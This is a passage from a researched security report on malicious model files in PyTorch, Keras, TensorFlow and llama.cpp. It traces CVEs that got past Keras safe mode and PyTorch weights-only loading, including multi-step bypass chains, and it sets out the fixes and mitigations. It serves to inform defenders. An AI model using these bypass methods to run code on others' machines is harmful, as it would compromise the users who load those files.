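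In practice the developers have not applied the exclusion that way. They fixed CVE-2025-32434. The GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) followed on 27 January 2026, three months after the change that listed memory corruption as a possible limit. It describes such corruption, caused by a malicious checkpoint loaded with the option on, and rates its severity 8.8. An engineer could not have worked out from the 2.6 policy that a particular failure could still count as a vulnerability after the developers had admitted that the protection might fail.

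llama.cpp's policy has a similar conflict. The developers list the folders of source code in which they accept vulnerability reports, and these include the package for reading and writing llama.cpp's model files. A flaw that a malicious file exploits there is inside the permitted folders, but it also concerns untrusted models, which are among the excluded topics. The policy does not settle which rule wins. Some of the other exclusions are clearer. For llama.cpp's server, the developers do not accept reports about the web interface, experimental features, or bugs that only let an attacker stop the service.

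For Keras, the exclusion in Joyce's text covers the passage about running other users' code. The text did not mention safe mode, so a researcher who found a way around the option had no written rule to go by. The person who reported the `.h5` problem first discussed it with Google's reward programme for open-source flaws, which advised contacting the Keras team directly. The reporter then emailed the address in Keras's policy and got no reply.

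### What a reader of one document would conclude

Suppose an engineer has downloaded an old PyTorch checkpoint that stores an entire model, not just its weights. With PyTorch 2.6 or later, the file fails to load in weights-only mode. The engineer's next step may depend on which text they read.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* reproduces the error message that users see first when weights-only loading refuses a file. The message offers two ways to load the file and tells users to take either only if they trust its source. The first is to turn weights-only loading off, which "will likely succeed" but can result in arbitrary code execution. The second is to keep it on and add the refused class or function to the allowlist. An engineer in a hurry will probably try the first, which removes all of the protection. In PyTorch's source code, the same message includes an explanation of the new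 default, which ends with the same condition: "Do it only if you got the file from a trusted source."

The note on serialization has simpler advice. For an old checkpoint that contains a whole model, the developers "recommend `weights_only=False`". That sentence has no condition about trust, although the error message printed below it does. PyTorch's note for release 2.6 has the same recommendation. When the default changed, Gawarecki gave similar instructions in *BC-Breaking Change*, a post on the developers' forum under the username mikaylagawarecki. She wrote that loading whole models goes against recommended practice and would now fail, and asked users to turn off `weights_only` in these cases.

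An engineer who opens the 2.6 policy instead will read that the option should never be turned off for an untrusted checkpoint. The reference page for 2.14 goes further and says not to load such a checkpoint at all. Both are compatible with the note and the forum post if those two are about trusted files. But someone who reads only the note's recommendation will find a setting to change, without the reference page's prohibition.

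What Keras users learn also depends on which document they read. The 2024 policy gives advice about sandboxes and prompt injection but does not mention safe mode. Users would probably conclude from the reference page that the default settings make loading safe. They would learn how to turn safe mode off from the error message that appears when Keras refuses to load a Lambda layer.

TensorFlow's security policy leaves little room to think that a SavedModel is harmless, but other sources are less clear. *Vulnerabilities in deep learning file formats*, published by the security company Snyk, has a table showing whether each format can contain exploits that run code during deserialization, and the entry for SavedModel is "No". That is defensible on a narrow reading, since the published attacks on SavedModel mostly run when the model makes a prediction. But an engineer choosing a format from the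 table would probably not notice that the column covers only deserialization, and might well think that a SavedModel is harmless.

Other people can also keep repeating a safety promise after a framework's developers have qualified it. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security problems, includes a check for risky uses of PyTorch's loading function. Bandit's *B614* lists weights-only loading as one of "two safe alternatives", without PyTorch's later limits. It also states that PyTorch will then load only tensors. PyTorch's own reference page also lists dictionaries, simple types such as numbers and text, and anything the user has added to the allowlist. An engineer who follows Bandit's advice clears the warning and may never open PyTorch's documentation.

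People who load models through one function may also miss a warning on another function's page. In November 2026, the security tracker for Debian Linux had eight new entries for flaws in other parts of PyTorch that open model files or saved code. One concerns a function that downloads weights from a web address and loads them. The tracker listed all eight as unfixed in every Debian release it covered. An engineer who calls such a function has no particular reason to read the page for `torch.load`, where the developers put their strictest warning.

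The table sorts the main statements about model files. The Keras entry combines the framework's 2024 policy with its documentation of safe mode and Lambda layers.

| Project | Warning | Promise | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | Models are programs; assume that an untrusted graph can run arbitrary code | None for untrusted model files | Harm from any use not described as safe, including untrusted models and checkpoints |
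| PyTorch, 2.6 policy | Models are programs; never load an untrusted checkpoint with weights-only loading off | Weights-only loading is "secure to our knowledge" | All topics in the advice on secure use, which include the promise itself |
| PyTorch, newer loading documentation | Never load data from an untrusted source | Weights-only loading limits what a file may build or call, but memory corruption may be possible | None |
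| Keras | Loading with safe mode off can run arbitrary code; saved Lambda code is potentially unsafe; shared models run other users' code | Safe mode refuses saved Lambda code in `.keras` files | All topics in the policy's advice on secure use, which does not mention safe mode |
| llama.cpp | Always run untrusted models in a sandbox | None for untrusted model files | All topics in the advice on secure use; flaws outside the listed folders; bugs that only stop the server |

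## Keras's safe mode: what it blocks and how it has failed

Keras's developers wrote safe mode to stop one attack, in which a Lambda layer in the model file contains the attacker's bytecode. With safe mode on, Keras raises an error when it finds the label `__lambda__` in the structure file, before it decodes the saved code. The source code excerpt in the GitHub Advisory Database's *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality* (2025) shows that this check only compares one name. The Lambda layer's own loading code, which JFrog excerpted, has a second check of the same kind.

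Users can turn the check off for a single loading call with `safe_mode=False`, or for the whole program with `keras.config.enable_unsafe_deserialization()`.

The CERT Coordination Center and JFrog both say that safe mode was introduced in Keras 2.13. TensorFlow's documentation for version 2.12 already lists it as on by default, so it may have arrived slightly earlier. In 2024, CERT advised users to upgrade to Keras 2.13 or later and leave safe mode on.

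The original check did not cover SavedModels, the older HDF5 files, functions that a file names without storing their code, or what Keras's other layers do with their settings. Passing showed only that a file had no saved function code where Keras looked for it. The file could still run code in other ways, and researchers found a series of them from 2025 on.

### Functions from outside Keras

The first was CVE-2025-1550, which Keras fixed in version 3.9, released on 4 March 2025. Before that, the loader imported whatever module the structure file named and fetched whatever object the file specified from it. Digregorio and colleagues found that if the object was an ordinary Python function, the loader made no further checks, so it would accept a function that starts other programs as though it were a layer. Keras then called the function with arguments from the file when it connected the layers.

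JFrog's researchers reached the same result through a Lambda layer that named a function, and they credit Peng Zhou with reporting the problem independently. Until then, according to Digregorio and colleagues, nobody had obtained a CVE for safe mode or the `.keras` format. Since several people found this flaw at around the same time, the lack of earlier CVEs probably meant that few people had looked for vulnerabilities.

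To fix this, Keras's developers added an allowlist. The loader now accepts a module only if the first part of its name is `keras`, `keras_hub`, `keras_cv` or `keras_nlp` (the last three are companion libraries), so it no longer accepts functions from Python's standard library.

For people who could not upgrade, the GitHub Advisory Database's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025) recommends loading only models from trusted sources and "model archives created with Keras". The second condition is hard to apply because an attacker can create an archive with Keras and then edit the text file inside it, and the recipient has no simple way to detect the change.

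### Functions from inside Keras

The allowlist restricted where a function came from but not what it did. JFrog pointed this out on 12 March 2025, eight days after the release of Keras 3.9. Keras has a function, normally used to fetch datasets, that downloads a file from a given web address to a given folder. A Lambda layer in a model file could supply both the address and the folder.

An attacker could therefore write a model file that, when loaded, saved a file of the attacker's choice to any folder the user could write to. JFrog's example was the file that lists who may log in remotely over SSH. An attacker who replaced that file could log in as the user. Because the model file would contain no Python code, safe mode would not block it.

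This flaw is tracked as CVE-2025-8747. It affects Keras 3.0.0 to 3.10.0, and version 3.11.0 fixed it. The GitHub Advisory Database published its entry on 12 August 2025, five months after JFrog publicly described the method. During those months, users of 3.9 or 3.10 who relied on warnings based on CVE numbers received none about this flaw.

CVE-2025-9906 used the same gap to turn safe mode off. The function that does this, `enable_unsafe_deserialization()`, is part of Keras, so the allowlist permitted it. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Keras is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), the attack went as follows:

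1. The user loads a `.keras` file with safe mode on.
2. An early entry in the structure file names the function that turns safe mode off, and Keras calls it.
3. A later entry contains a Lambda layer with saved code. Keras would have refused it a moment before, but now rebuilds it.

Digregorio and colleagues, who reported this flaw, demonstrated it with a slightly different third step, in which the file called Keras's own loading function on a second model. They also used the download function as an optional step. The two CVEs thus came from overlapping reports, one from them and one from Andrey Polkovnichenko at JFrog.

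Polkovnichenko had suggested three remedies: an option to refuse every Lambda layer, an option for users to list the functions that a Lambda layer may call, and an audit of the four permitted packages for dangerous functions. In version 3.11.0, Keras's developers instead required anything a file names to belong to the class of objects that Keras is designed to save, rather than just be in a Keras package. They also blocked several Keras utilities by name, including the ones in the demonstration by Digregorio and colleagues.

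The requirement about saveable objects is the stronger part of this fix because it also excludes functions that nobody has recognized as dangerous. A list of blocked utilities stops only what is on it, and someone has to remember to update it when Keras adds a function.

### HDF5 files and the option that had no effect

The flaw in the older HDF5 format, CVE-2025-9905, was easier to exploit because an attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer with saved bytecode. Keras's `load_model` function chooses how to load a file by its extension. For a `.keras` file, it passed the user's `safe_mode` setting to the code that rebuilds the model. For an `.h5` or `.hdf5` file, it called an older loading function without passing on `safe_mode`. The older function did not check for saved code, even when the user had turned safe mode on.

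The CERT Coordination Center reported in April 2024 that Keras did not check HDF5 files, 17 months before the advisory for CVE-2025-9905. The reporter of CVE-2025-9905 suggested in the GitHub Advisory Database that Keras raise an error whenever someone uses `safe_mode=True` with an HDF5 file.

Google's security team, which had stopped treating safe mode as a security boundary, declined to fix the problem. Keras's own team fixed it in version 3.11.3 and did more than the reporter had asked. According to Digregorio and colleagues, Keras now passes the safe mode setting to the older function, which refuses saved Lambda code and applies the restrictions on named functions from 3.11.0. As a result, someone with a harmless old HDF5 model that contains a saved lambda now gets an error by default and has to turn safe mode off to load it.

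The table shows what happened when a user ran `load_model(path, safe_mode=True)` on four hostile files. Each file is assumed to use only the method listed, so the first does not also try to turn safe mode off.

| Hostile file | Keras 3.0–3.8 | Keras 3.9–3.10 | Keras 3.11.0–3.11.2 | Keras 3.11.3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras` with saved bytecode in a Lambda layer | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
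| `.keras` that names a function from Python's standard library | Function runs | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `.keras` that names Keras's download function | Function runs | Function runs | Refused | Refused |
| `.h5` with saved bytecode in a Lambda layer | Code runs | Code runs | Code runs | Refused |

An engineer testing safe mode would probably have tried the first file, seen the error and concluded that the option worked. Until Keras 3.11.3, an attacker who got the same error could avoid it just by saving the same model with a different file extension.

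### Layers that load something else

Some of Keras's built-in layers contain all or part of a model from another framework. To restore such a layer, Keras must load the other framework's data, and for some time it did so whether or not safe mode was on.

The security company HiddenLayer reported the first case, CVE-2025-49655, in *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025). The TorchModuleWrapper layer lets a developer use a PyTorch component inside a Keras model. Keras saves the component as a pickle, converts it to text and puts the text in the structure file. On loading, Keras decoded the text and passed the resulting pickle to PyTorch's loading function with weights-only loading explicitly turned off. A pickle can name any function on the machine, so the attacker regained the freedom that Keras had removed in 3.9.

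None of the earlier restrictions applied here. TorchModuleWrapper is a Keras layer, so the file was allowed to name it. The pickle was stored as text among the layer's settings, without the `__lambda__` label. The victim needed PyTorch installed, but Keras did not have to use it for calculations. One of HiddenLayer's demonstrations ran with JAX, a different numerical library.

The flaw affects versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. Version 3.11.0 also fixed the download function and the switch for safe mode, so engineers who upgraded promptly for those fixes got the new flaw too. HiddenLayer reported the flaw to Keras's developers on 30 July 2025, and they published a fix two weeks later, which is included in version 3.11.3. According to the security company Miggo, the method that rebuilds the layer had made no safety check, and the fix changed that method.

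The public warning came about two months after the fix. HiddenLayer disclosed the flaw on 17 October, after its last attempt to coordinate the announcement got no reply. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, was published the same day. Until then, users could install the fix, but scanners that rely on CVE numbers could not detect the flaw.

HiddenLayer scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10, while several other flaws in safe mode received 8.8. The score is higher only because HiddenLayer recorded that the attack needs no action by the user. But someone has to load the file, as with the other flaws, so the higher score is weak evidence that this one was more dangerous.

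Keras 3.12.0 fixed two more flaws involving hostile files loaded in safe mode, CVE-2025-12058 and CVE-2025-12060. The Keras release notes also describe a change to two layers that look up words or numbers in a vocabulary. If a developer created such a layer from a vocabulary file, earlier versions saved only the file's path, so the model file determined which file Keras would look for on the recipient's machine. Keras now saves the vocabulary itself.

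The next flaw that let an attacker run code also involved a path. A TFSMLayer lets a developer use a SavedModel as one layer of a Keras model. The `.keras` file stores the SavedModel's path, and Keras loaded whatever it found there, even with safe mode on. According to the CVE Program's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-1462, the attacker's code then ran during inference, when the user used the model to make a prediction.

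A test that only loaded the `.keras` file would therefore have missed the attack, and it would also miss most published attacks on SavedModel. Red Hat, a software company whose products include Keras, added its own description to the same entry, saying that the attack happens during loading. According to the main description and Keras's release notes, it happens when the model runs, which fits how the layer works. The attack is also limited in practice because the attacker has to put the SavedModel somewhere the victim's machine can reach, such as in the same download.

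Keras 3.13.2 rebuilds a TFSMLayer only if the user has turned safe mode off. The developers also added this restriction to Keras 3.12.1. The CVE entry lists every version before 3.13.2 as affected, so a scanner that follows it literally will report 3.12.1 as vulnerable even though it has the fix.

By this point safe mode refused to load saved lambda code, unsafe PyTorch components and external SavedModels, but the definition of safe mode on Keras's reference page mentions only lambdas. A user whose model contains a TFSMLayer would not learn from that page why loading fails.

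### An unset option treated as "off"

In July 2026 the CVE Program's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026) described CVE-2026-12481, a flaw in the original check for saved bytecode. Keras turns safe mode on by default for the duration of a `load_model` call. But it also has public functions that rebuild a single layer from its settings without loading a whole file, and when a program used these outside `load_model`, safe mode may not have been set.

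Safe mode could therefore be on, off or unset. The Lambda layer's loading code used the value passed to it or, if there was none, the value set for the surrounding operation. If neither was set, the result was `None`, which Python treats as false, so Keras skipped the check and rebuilt the attacker's function from the saved bytecode. Safe mode was off by default in these calls, although the developers had meant it to be on.

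Corgea compared the source code before and after the fix. Keras 3.15.0 distinguishes an unset value from an explicit "off" and applies the check unless the value is explicitly "off", so a programmer who forgets about safe mode now gets the protection.

The flaw matters most to people who build tools around models, such as a service that accepts layer settings from users or a program that converts models between formats. It did not affect engineers who only load files with `load_model`. The CVE entry also lists `clone_model`, which copies a model already in memory. If that model came from a hostile file, the saved code would normally have had to get past an earlier check.

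The sources disagree about which versions the flaw affects. The CVE entry lists only 3.14.0, but Corgea found the faulty line in 3.14.1 as well. *Keras* (2026), an entry in the PyPA Advisory Database, a public collection of flaws in Python packages, lists every version before 3.12.3, and also 3.13.0 to 3.14.1. That range includes releases that predate safe mode, which had no check to bypass but would run saved lambda code anyway. Upgrading to 3.12.3 or 3.15.0 is sensible whichever source is right. For those who can't upgrade yet, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481* recommends explicitly turning safe mode on around each such call and rebuilding models only from trusted sources.

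The PyTorch wrapper layer had the same problem. A 2025 fix made it respect safe mode, but Keras still loaded the pickle without restrictions when a program called the layer's loading method directly and had not set safe mode. This flaw is CVE-2026-12484. The description in the GitHub Advisory Database's entry, *Keras* (2026), lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but the entry's list of releases gives 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed. Turning safe mode on explicitly blocks the attack whether or not 3.15.0 is fixed, so it is a sensible precaution for anyone on that version who handles layer settings from untrusted sources.

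### Paths, links and memory

Several other recent flaws concern how Keras handles the file itself. An HDF5 file can contain an external link, which points to data in another file, so a weights file could make Keras read data from elsewhere on the machine. Keras 3.13.2 blocked these links, but the checks for older `.h5` models again came later, in Keras 3.14.1. That release also blocked virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature, which presents data stored elsewhere as if it were local. Keras 3.12.2 added the same protection to the 3.12 series.

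According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-12479*, Keras 3.14.0 built folder paths from layer names without handling them properly. Whoever writes a model file chooses those names, and a name containing the symbols for "go up one folder" can lead outside the intended folder (path traversal). Keras 3.14.1 and 3.12.2 also tightened the path checks for unpacking archives, including `.keras` files.

A hostile file can also declare an enormous array of weights, so that Keras tries to allocate more memory than the machine has and the operating system ends the program. Keras's developers first fixed this in a tool for editing model files. The security company Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-12570, a vulnerability that causes the same failure through `load_model`, which the earlier fix did not cover. It affects versions up to and including 3.15.0. An attacker cannot use it to run code, but could use it to repeatedly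 crash a service that loads user-submitted models.

### How much protection the fixes have added

Keras's developers have repeatedly reduced what a model file may name. At first a file could name any function on the machine, then anything in four packages, and then only objects that Keras is designed to save, except for some blocked utilities. The developers then restricted two layers. After each fix, attacks either used something that Keras still permitted, such as the download function or the PyTorch wrapper, or took a route that Keras did not check, such as the older file format or a direct call to a layer's loading method. The check for `__lambda__` itself worked whenever safe mode was on and Keras reached it.

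The developers cannot block everything, because Keras has to look up at least its own layers by name to rebuild a model. Every permitted layer is code that accepts settings from the file, and someone has to make sure that none of those settings can do harm. The PyTorch wrapper and the TFSMLayer were both ordinary features added because users wanted them.

Safe mode is still worth having and leaving on. Without it, an attacker can put any program in the file using a Lambda layer and a few lines of Python. Safe mode forces the attacker to find a permitted function or layer that does something harmful with arguments a file can supply, and that method may stop working with the next release. A current version of Keras would not load a Lambda layer like the one in the test file uploaded to VirusTotal in 2022, in either the new or the old format, unless the user turned safe mode off. It is on by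 default, so most users never have to think about it.

The maintainers' record also counts in safe mode's favour. They extended it to HDF5 files when they could have pointed out that the documentation had always excluded that format. Digregorio and colleagues, whose paper is otherwise critical of safe mode, credit the maintainers with a commitment to securing the old format. The maintainers also fixed the PyTorch wrapper within two weeks of HiddenLayer's report and have backported several fixes to the 3.12 series for people who cannot move to the newest version.

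There is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. Researchers reported them, usually with a harmless demonstration. The CVE Program's entry for CVE-2026-1462 includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation. CISA made the assessment in April 2026, on the day the entry appeared, so it is weak evidence of what happened afterwards.

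A larger weakness is that the fixes protect only people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that after the release of Keras 3.9.0, versions of Keras 2 from 2023 still had far more downloads than most releases of Keras 3. Automated systems account for many downloads, and the researchers do not present the figures as proof, but the figures suggest that many machines run a version of Keras without the later fixes. The line `load_model(path, safe_mode=True)` looks the same in all of these versions, so an engineer reviewing a script also has to know which version of Keras will run it.

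## PyTorch's weights-only loading

Keras stores a model's structure as text, and safe mode checks that text for a few dangerous entries. PyTorch's developers had a harder problem because a PyTorch checkpoint is a pickle, and a pickle can name any function on the machine. They wrote a restricted pickle reader that builds only a short list of object types, and `torch.load` uses it instead of Python's when run with `weights_only=True`.

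### How the restricted reader works

According to PyTorch's note on serialization, `torch.save` has written a zip archive by default since version 1.6. The archive contains one pickle and a folder of raw data. Each file in the folder is a block of numbers that PyTorch calls a storage, and the pickle describes what to build from these blocks. A PyTorch version of the small model from the Keras guide would have a `state_dict` with two tensors, one for the 32 weights and one for the added constant. The pickle would record each tensor's name, shape and number type, and which storage holds its values.

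To restore a tensor, the pickle names a PyTorch function that assembles tensors and calls it with these details, so the restricted reader can't block all function calls. Like Python's reader, the restricted one, implemented in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, processes the pickle's instructions one at a time using a stack and a memo, but it limits what those instructions may do. The table compares the two readers, using PyTorch 2.6 for the restricted one.

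| Instruction | Python's pickle | Restricted reader |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL: fetch a named item | Imports the module and fetches any class or function | Looks up the name on an allowlist and imports nothing |
| REDUCE: call a function | Calls any function | Calls only functions on the allowlist |
| NEWOBJ: create an object | Accepts any class | Accepts only classes on the allowlist |
| BUILD: restore an object's saved state | Accepts any object | Accepts only objects of permitted types |
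| APPEND: add an item to a list | Accepts anything that behaves like a list | Accepts only real lists |

The default allowlist covers PyTorch's tensor, storage and number types, a few basic Python types such as sets and complex numbers, and about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors. The developers left out the functions of NumPy, a widely used library for numerical arrays, because "we don't have control over the numpy functions", according to a comment in the code.

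When the restricted reader reaches the GLOBAL instruction in the hostile pickle described earlier, it checks its allowlist for the command-running function. The function isn't listed, so the reader stops with an error before calling it.

### From an option to the default

Weights-only loading was originally off by default. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that this would change, and version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, turned it on by default.

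In her announcement of the change, Gawarecki cited a recent attack at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. An intern had attacked large training runs there, partly by inserting code into model checkpoints. A rule against loading strangers' files would not have helped, because the attacker was an insider. Gawarecki expected the new default to "incrementally improve" the safety of `torch.load`.

Ordinary `state_dict` files still loaded. Files containing a whole model stopped loading because they refer to the classes of the model and its layers, which are not on the allowlist. Files with NumPy arrays or custom tensor types also failed until users added the missing items to the allowlist, often finding them one error message at a time. Gawarecki recommended TorchFix, a tool that finds where a program doesn't set `weights_only` explicitly.

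PyTorch uses weights-only loading by default unless programmers give `torch.load` their own replacement for Python's pickle module. If they supply a replacement and also request weights-only loading, version 2.6 raises an error because it can't use both the replacement and the weights-only reader.

### TorchScript files and CVE-2025-32434

The restriction helps only if PyTorch loads the file with the restricted reader. Before version 2.6, it did not use that reader for TorchScript files, which store the model as a program that a separate engine inside PyTorch can run without Python.

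TorchScript files have their own loading function, `torch.jit.load`, but `torch.load` also accepted them. PyTorch's *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load* added this support by making `torch.load` check the archive for a file that marks it as TorchScript. If the file was there, `torch.load` passed the archive to `torch.jit.load` and showed a warning that recommended calling that function directly. After the developers added weights-only loading, `torch.load` still passed TorchScript archives to `torch.jit.load`, regardless of the new option.

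*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), a talk at the DEF CON security conference by two Alibaba Cloud security engineers, describes how they found the gap. They noticed that `torch.load` accepted TorchScript with `weights_only=True`, studied the engine and eventually got it to run their own code. They say the option's security had gone "unchallenged" for years. Keras's safe mode similarly had no CVEs before 2025.

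They also presented the work at Black Hat, another security conference. According to Conference Intel's summary of the talk, *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, the engine has more than 2,000 built-in operators, and the researchers used one that writes files and one that reads them. These operators pose much the same danger as TensorFlow's `WriteFile` and `ReadFile` in a SavedModel. The attack worked against vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, and Hugging Face's Transformers library, according to the same summary.

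PyTorch 2.6 rejects TorchScript files when weights-only loading is on. This protects people who use the option from malicious TorchScript files, but it does not limit what a TorchScript program can do when loaded another way.

PyTorch released the fix eleven weeks before the public warning. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, dates from 18 April and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10. It lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. Until then, an engineer who had stayed on 2.5 and set `weights_only=True` had no CVE showing that the setting was not enough. According to Conference Intel, others remained exposed for longer because the projects they used required a specific older version of PyTorch.

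Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports a later attack from Black Hat Asia 2026. TorchScript files again reached a memory flaw despite `weights_only=True`, this time in a live installation of the search software OpenSearch. The newsletter does not name a PyTorch version. PyTorch 2.6 refuses such files, so the installation may have used an older release, but the newsletter is too short to rule out a new way around the refusal.

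### CVE-2026-24747 and memory corruption

The next flaw was inside the restricted reader. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) credits Zhou with this one too and describes two missing checks, either of which could let a file corrupt memory.

One flaw concerned the instructions SETITEM and SETITEMS, which store values in a dictionary. In the PyTorch 2.6 source code, the loader checks that APPEND's target is a list but does not check that SETITEM's target is a dictionary. A file could apply SETITEM to another kind of object and overwrite memory it should not have been able to reach.

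The other concerned the sizes of storages. The pickle declares how many numbers a storage contains, and the numbers are in a separate file in the archive. PyTorch did not check that the two sizes matched. If the pickle declared a large storage and the data file was tiny, the resulting tensor could extend past the memory PyTorch had allocated for it.

An attacker could exploit either flaw without getting a forbidden function past the allowlist. An allowlist controls which classes and functions a file may use, but the code that reads the file also has to check every number and object the file supplies to them.

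PyTorch (2026) released the fix in version 2.10 on 21 January, six days before the advisory. But many people get PyTorch through other channels. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, the packages in two releases of Debian Linux, as vulnerable. The 2.6.0 package has the restriction on by default and includes the TorchScript fix, but lacks the fix from 2.10.

Some scanners may also miss the memory flaws because of the package name in the advisory. People install PyTorch from Python's public package index as `torch`, and the GitHub Advisory Database's entry for the TorchScript flaw uses that name. OSV's entry for the memory flaws instead names `pytorch` and lists only two affected releases, 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. A scanner that relied on this entry alone would probably not flag `torch` 2.9.

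Someone else had apparently found the size mismatch independently. In *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, Cherny (2026) writes that she reported such a flaw on 23 December 2025, while working for the security company Cato Networks. PyTorch's security team closed her report as out of scope on 29 January, two days after the advisory on what seems to be the same problem. If the two flaws are the same, version 2.10 and later include the fix, but her April 2026 article mentions neither that version nor the CVE.

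The developers have since added a check for sparse tensors. According to PyTorch's `torch.load` reference page, weights-only loading in version 2.14 always verifies that the positions of a sparse tensor's stored values are valid, even though this can be slow for large checkpoints. The check does not cover sparse tensors that the user's own code builds later.

Other code that uses a checkpoint's values has the same problem. *AI Security at Scale*, a conference talk by Keys on memory errors in software that runs models, describes a case in which values from a checkpoint caused a tool called GPTQModel to read outside the proper area of memory while preparing the weights. A loading function cannot easily prevent this because it has no information about what later code will do with each number.

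### The same line in PyTorch 2.5, 2.6 and 2.14

When a script calls `torch.load("model.pt")` with no other options, PyTorch 2.5 warns about the coming change and uses Python's ordinary pickle. Versions 2.6 and 2.14 use the restricted reader. The table also shows what 2.5 does with `weights_only=True`.

| Contents of `model.pt` | 2.5 | 2.5 with `weights_only=True` | 2.6 | 2.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
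| `state_dict` of ordinary tensors | Loads | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| Whole model | Loads if its class is available | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Pickle that names a function for running commands | Function runs | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Hostile TorchScript program | Can run code | Can run code | Refused | Refused |
| Checkpoint made to exploit CVE-2026-24747 | Attacker has easier methods | Can corrupt memory | Can corrupt memory | Known flaws fixed |

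The TorchScript entry for 2.14 is based on the assumption that the developers have kept the refusal they added in 2.6. Version 2.14 came out on 2 September 2026, and PyTorch (2026) announced 2.15 on 28 October.

Engineers will notice the difference most in the row for whole models. A script that had worked for years stops with an error after an upgrade to 2.6, even though the file may be harmless, and the engineer has to decide how to get it working again.

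### Ways around the restriction

The error message described earlier suggests turning the restriction off or extending the allowlist. The source code of PyTorch 2.6's loading function shows that users also see the suggestion to turn it off in cases where doing so is much riskier.

The restricted reader always refuses four modules (`os`, `posix`, `nt` and `sys`), even if the user tries to allow something from them. Three of them give access to the operating system, and a file of weights doesn't need them, so a pickle that names one is probably hostile. Yet the error message begins with the statement that loading with the restriction off will likely succeed. It also includes a warning about arbitrary code execution and the need for a trusted source, and it ends with a notice that the module is blocked. The developers could have advised the user not to load the file.

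Loading a TorchScript file produces the same suggestion. Following it restores the behaviour of PyTorch 2.5, in which `torch.load` passes the file to the TorchScript engine.

Extending the allowlist is safer because everything else stays restricted. But an allowlisted function can run with any arguments the file supplies, and the loader can create an allowlisted class and restore its state from the file. In a documentation example, PyTorch tells users to check that a class is safe "when loaded from an arbitrary checkpoint". This is a stricter test than whether the class comes from a reputable library. TensorFlow Probability is reputable, but its DistributionLambda class still ran code supplied by the model file.

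An item added with `add_safe_globals` stays on the allowlist until the program ends or someone clears the list, which may be longer than the engineer intended. If an engineer allows a class for a colleague's checkpoint, a stranger's checkpoint loaded later in the same program can use that class too. The alternative, `safe_globals`, allows an item only within a marked block of code.

PyTorch also has a function, `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, that lists the names in a file that are not on the allowlist. It examines the pickle without executing it, so an engineer can see the names before deciding whether to load the file. The list may be incomplete because some types, such as NumPy's number types, appear only during loading. In that case the restricted reader still rejects the file and raises another error.

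Two environment variables, which are settings outside the program's code, can change how `torch.load` behaves. `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` turns the restriction on for every call, even where the code turns it off. `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` turns it off only for calls that don't set the option, and PyTorch then displays a warning. If both are set, PyTorch raises an error.

The variables are meant for people who can't edit the code that calls `torch.load`, for example because it belongs to a library. Someone might set the second one to load a single old file and then forget about it. Every call in the program that relied on the new default would then use ordinary pickle, and a colleague who reviewed only the code couldn't tell. Writing `weights_only=True` in each call prevents this, so it is worth doing even in versions where it is the default.

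The developers recommend turning the restriction off for an old checkpoint that contains a whole model, which saves the tedious work of checking and allowing every class in it. An engineer who trusts the file only has to turn the restriction off once, because they can then save the model's `state_dict` and load that file with the restriction on.

### Loading functions without the restriction

The `weights_only` option belongs to `torch.load`, so other functions are protected only if they pass the file to `torch.load` and leave the restriction on. `torch.jit.load` does not do this. It runs TorchScript's own engine, and in PyTorch 2.6 `torch.load` passes it no restriction. The security company Palo Alto Networks has a category in its threat database called *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Suspected at Model Load Time*. AI-Radar, a technology news site, reports that PyTorch 2.10 deprecated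 TorchScript in favour of a newer tool, `torch.export`. Deprecated features usually remain available for some time, so people will probably keep loading TorchScript files for a while.

The restriction also does not cover the scripts that `torch.hub.load` runs. The Debian entry mentioned earlier suggests that engineers should not assume the new default applies to the function it describes, which downloads and loads weights.

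Developers of libraries built on PyTorch choose how their code loads checkpoints. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular collection of image models through which a hostile checkpoint could run code on the machine of anyone who opened it. The advisory appeared on 30 July 2026, eighteen months after PyTorch made weights-only loading the default. The library's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26.

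In other cases the danger depends on the installed version of PyTorch. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes a checkpoint-shrinking script that calls `torch.load` "without enabling" weights-only loading. If the script leaves the option out, PyTorch 2.5 loads the file with ordinary pickle, while 2.6 uses the restricted reader. If the script turns the option off, it is unsafe with every version. An engineer who runs other people's tools can cover both cases by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, though this has no effect on code that calls `torch.jit.load` or Python's pickle directly.

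### Where the model's code comes from

An engineer also needs the model's Python class to use a `state_dict`. An established library may already include the class for a common design, but the engineer often gets the class for a new or unusual design from the same place as the weights, and `torch.load` cannot control what that code does.

PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* advises distributing weights and code separately, but this helps only if engineers get the code from a source they have better reason to trust.

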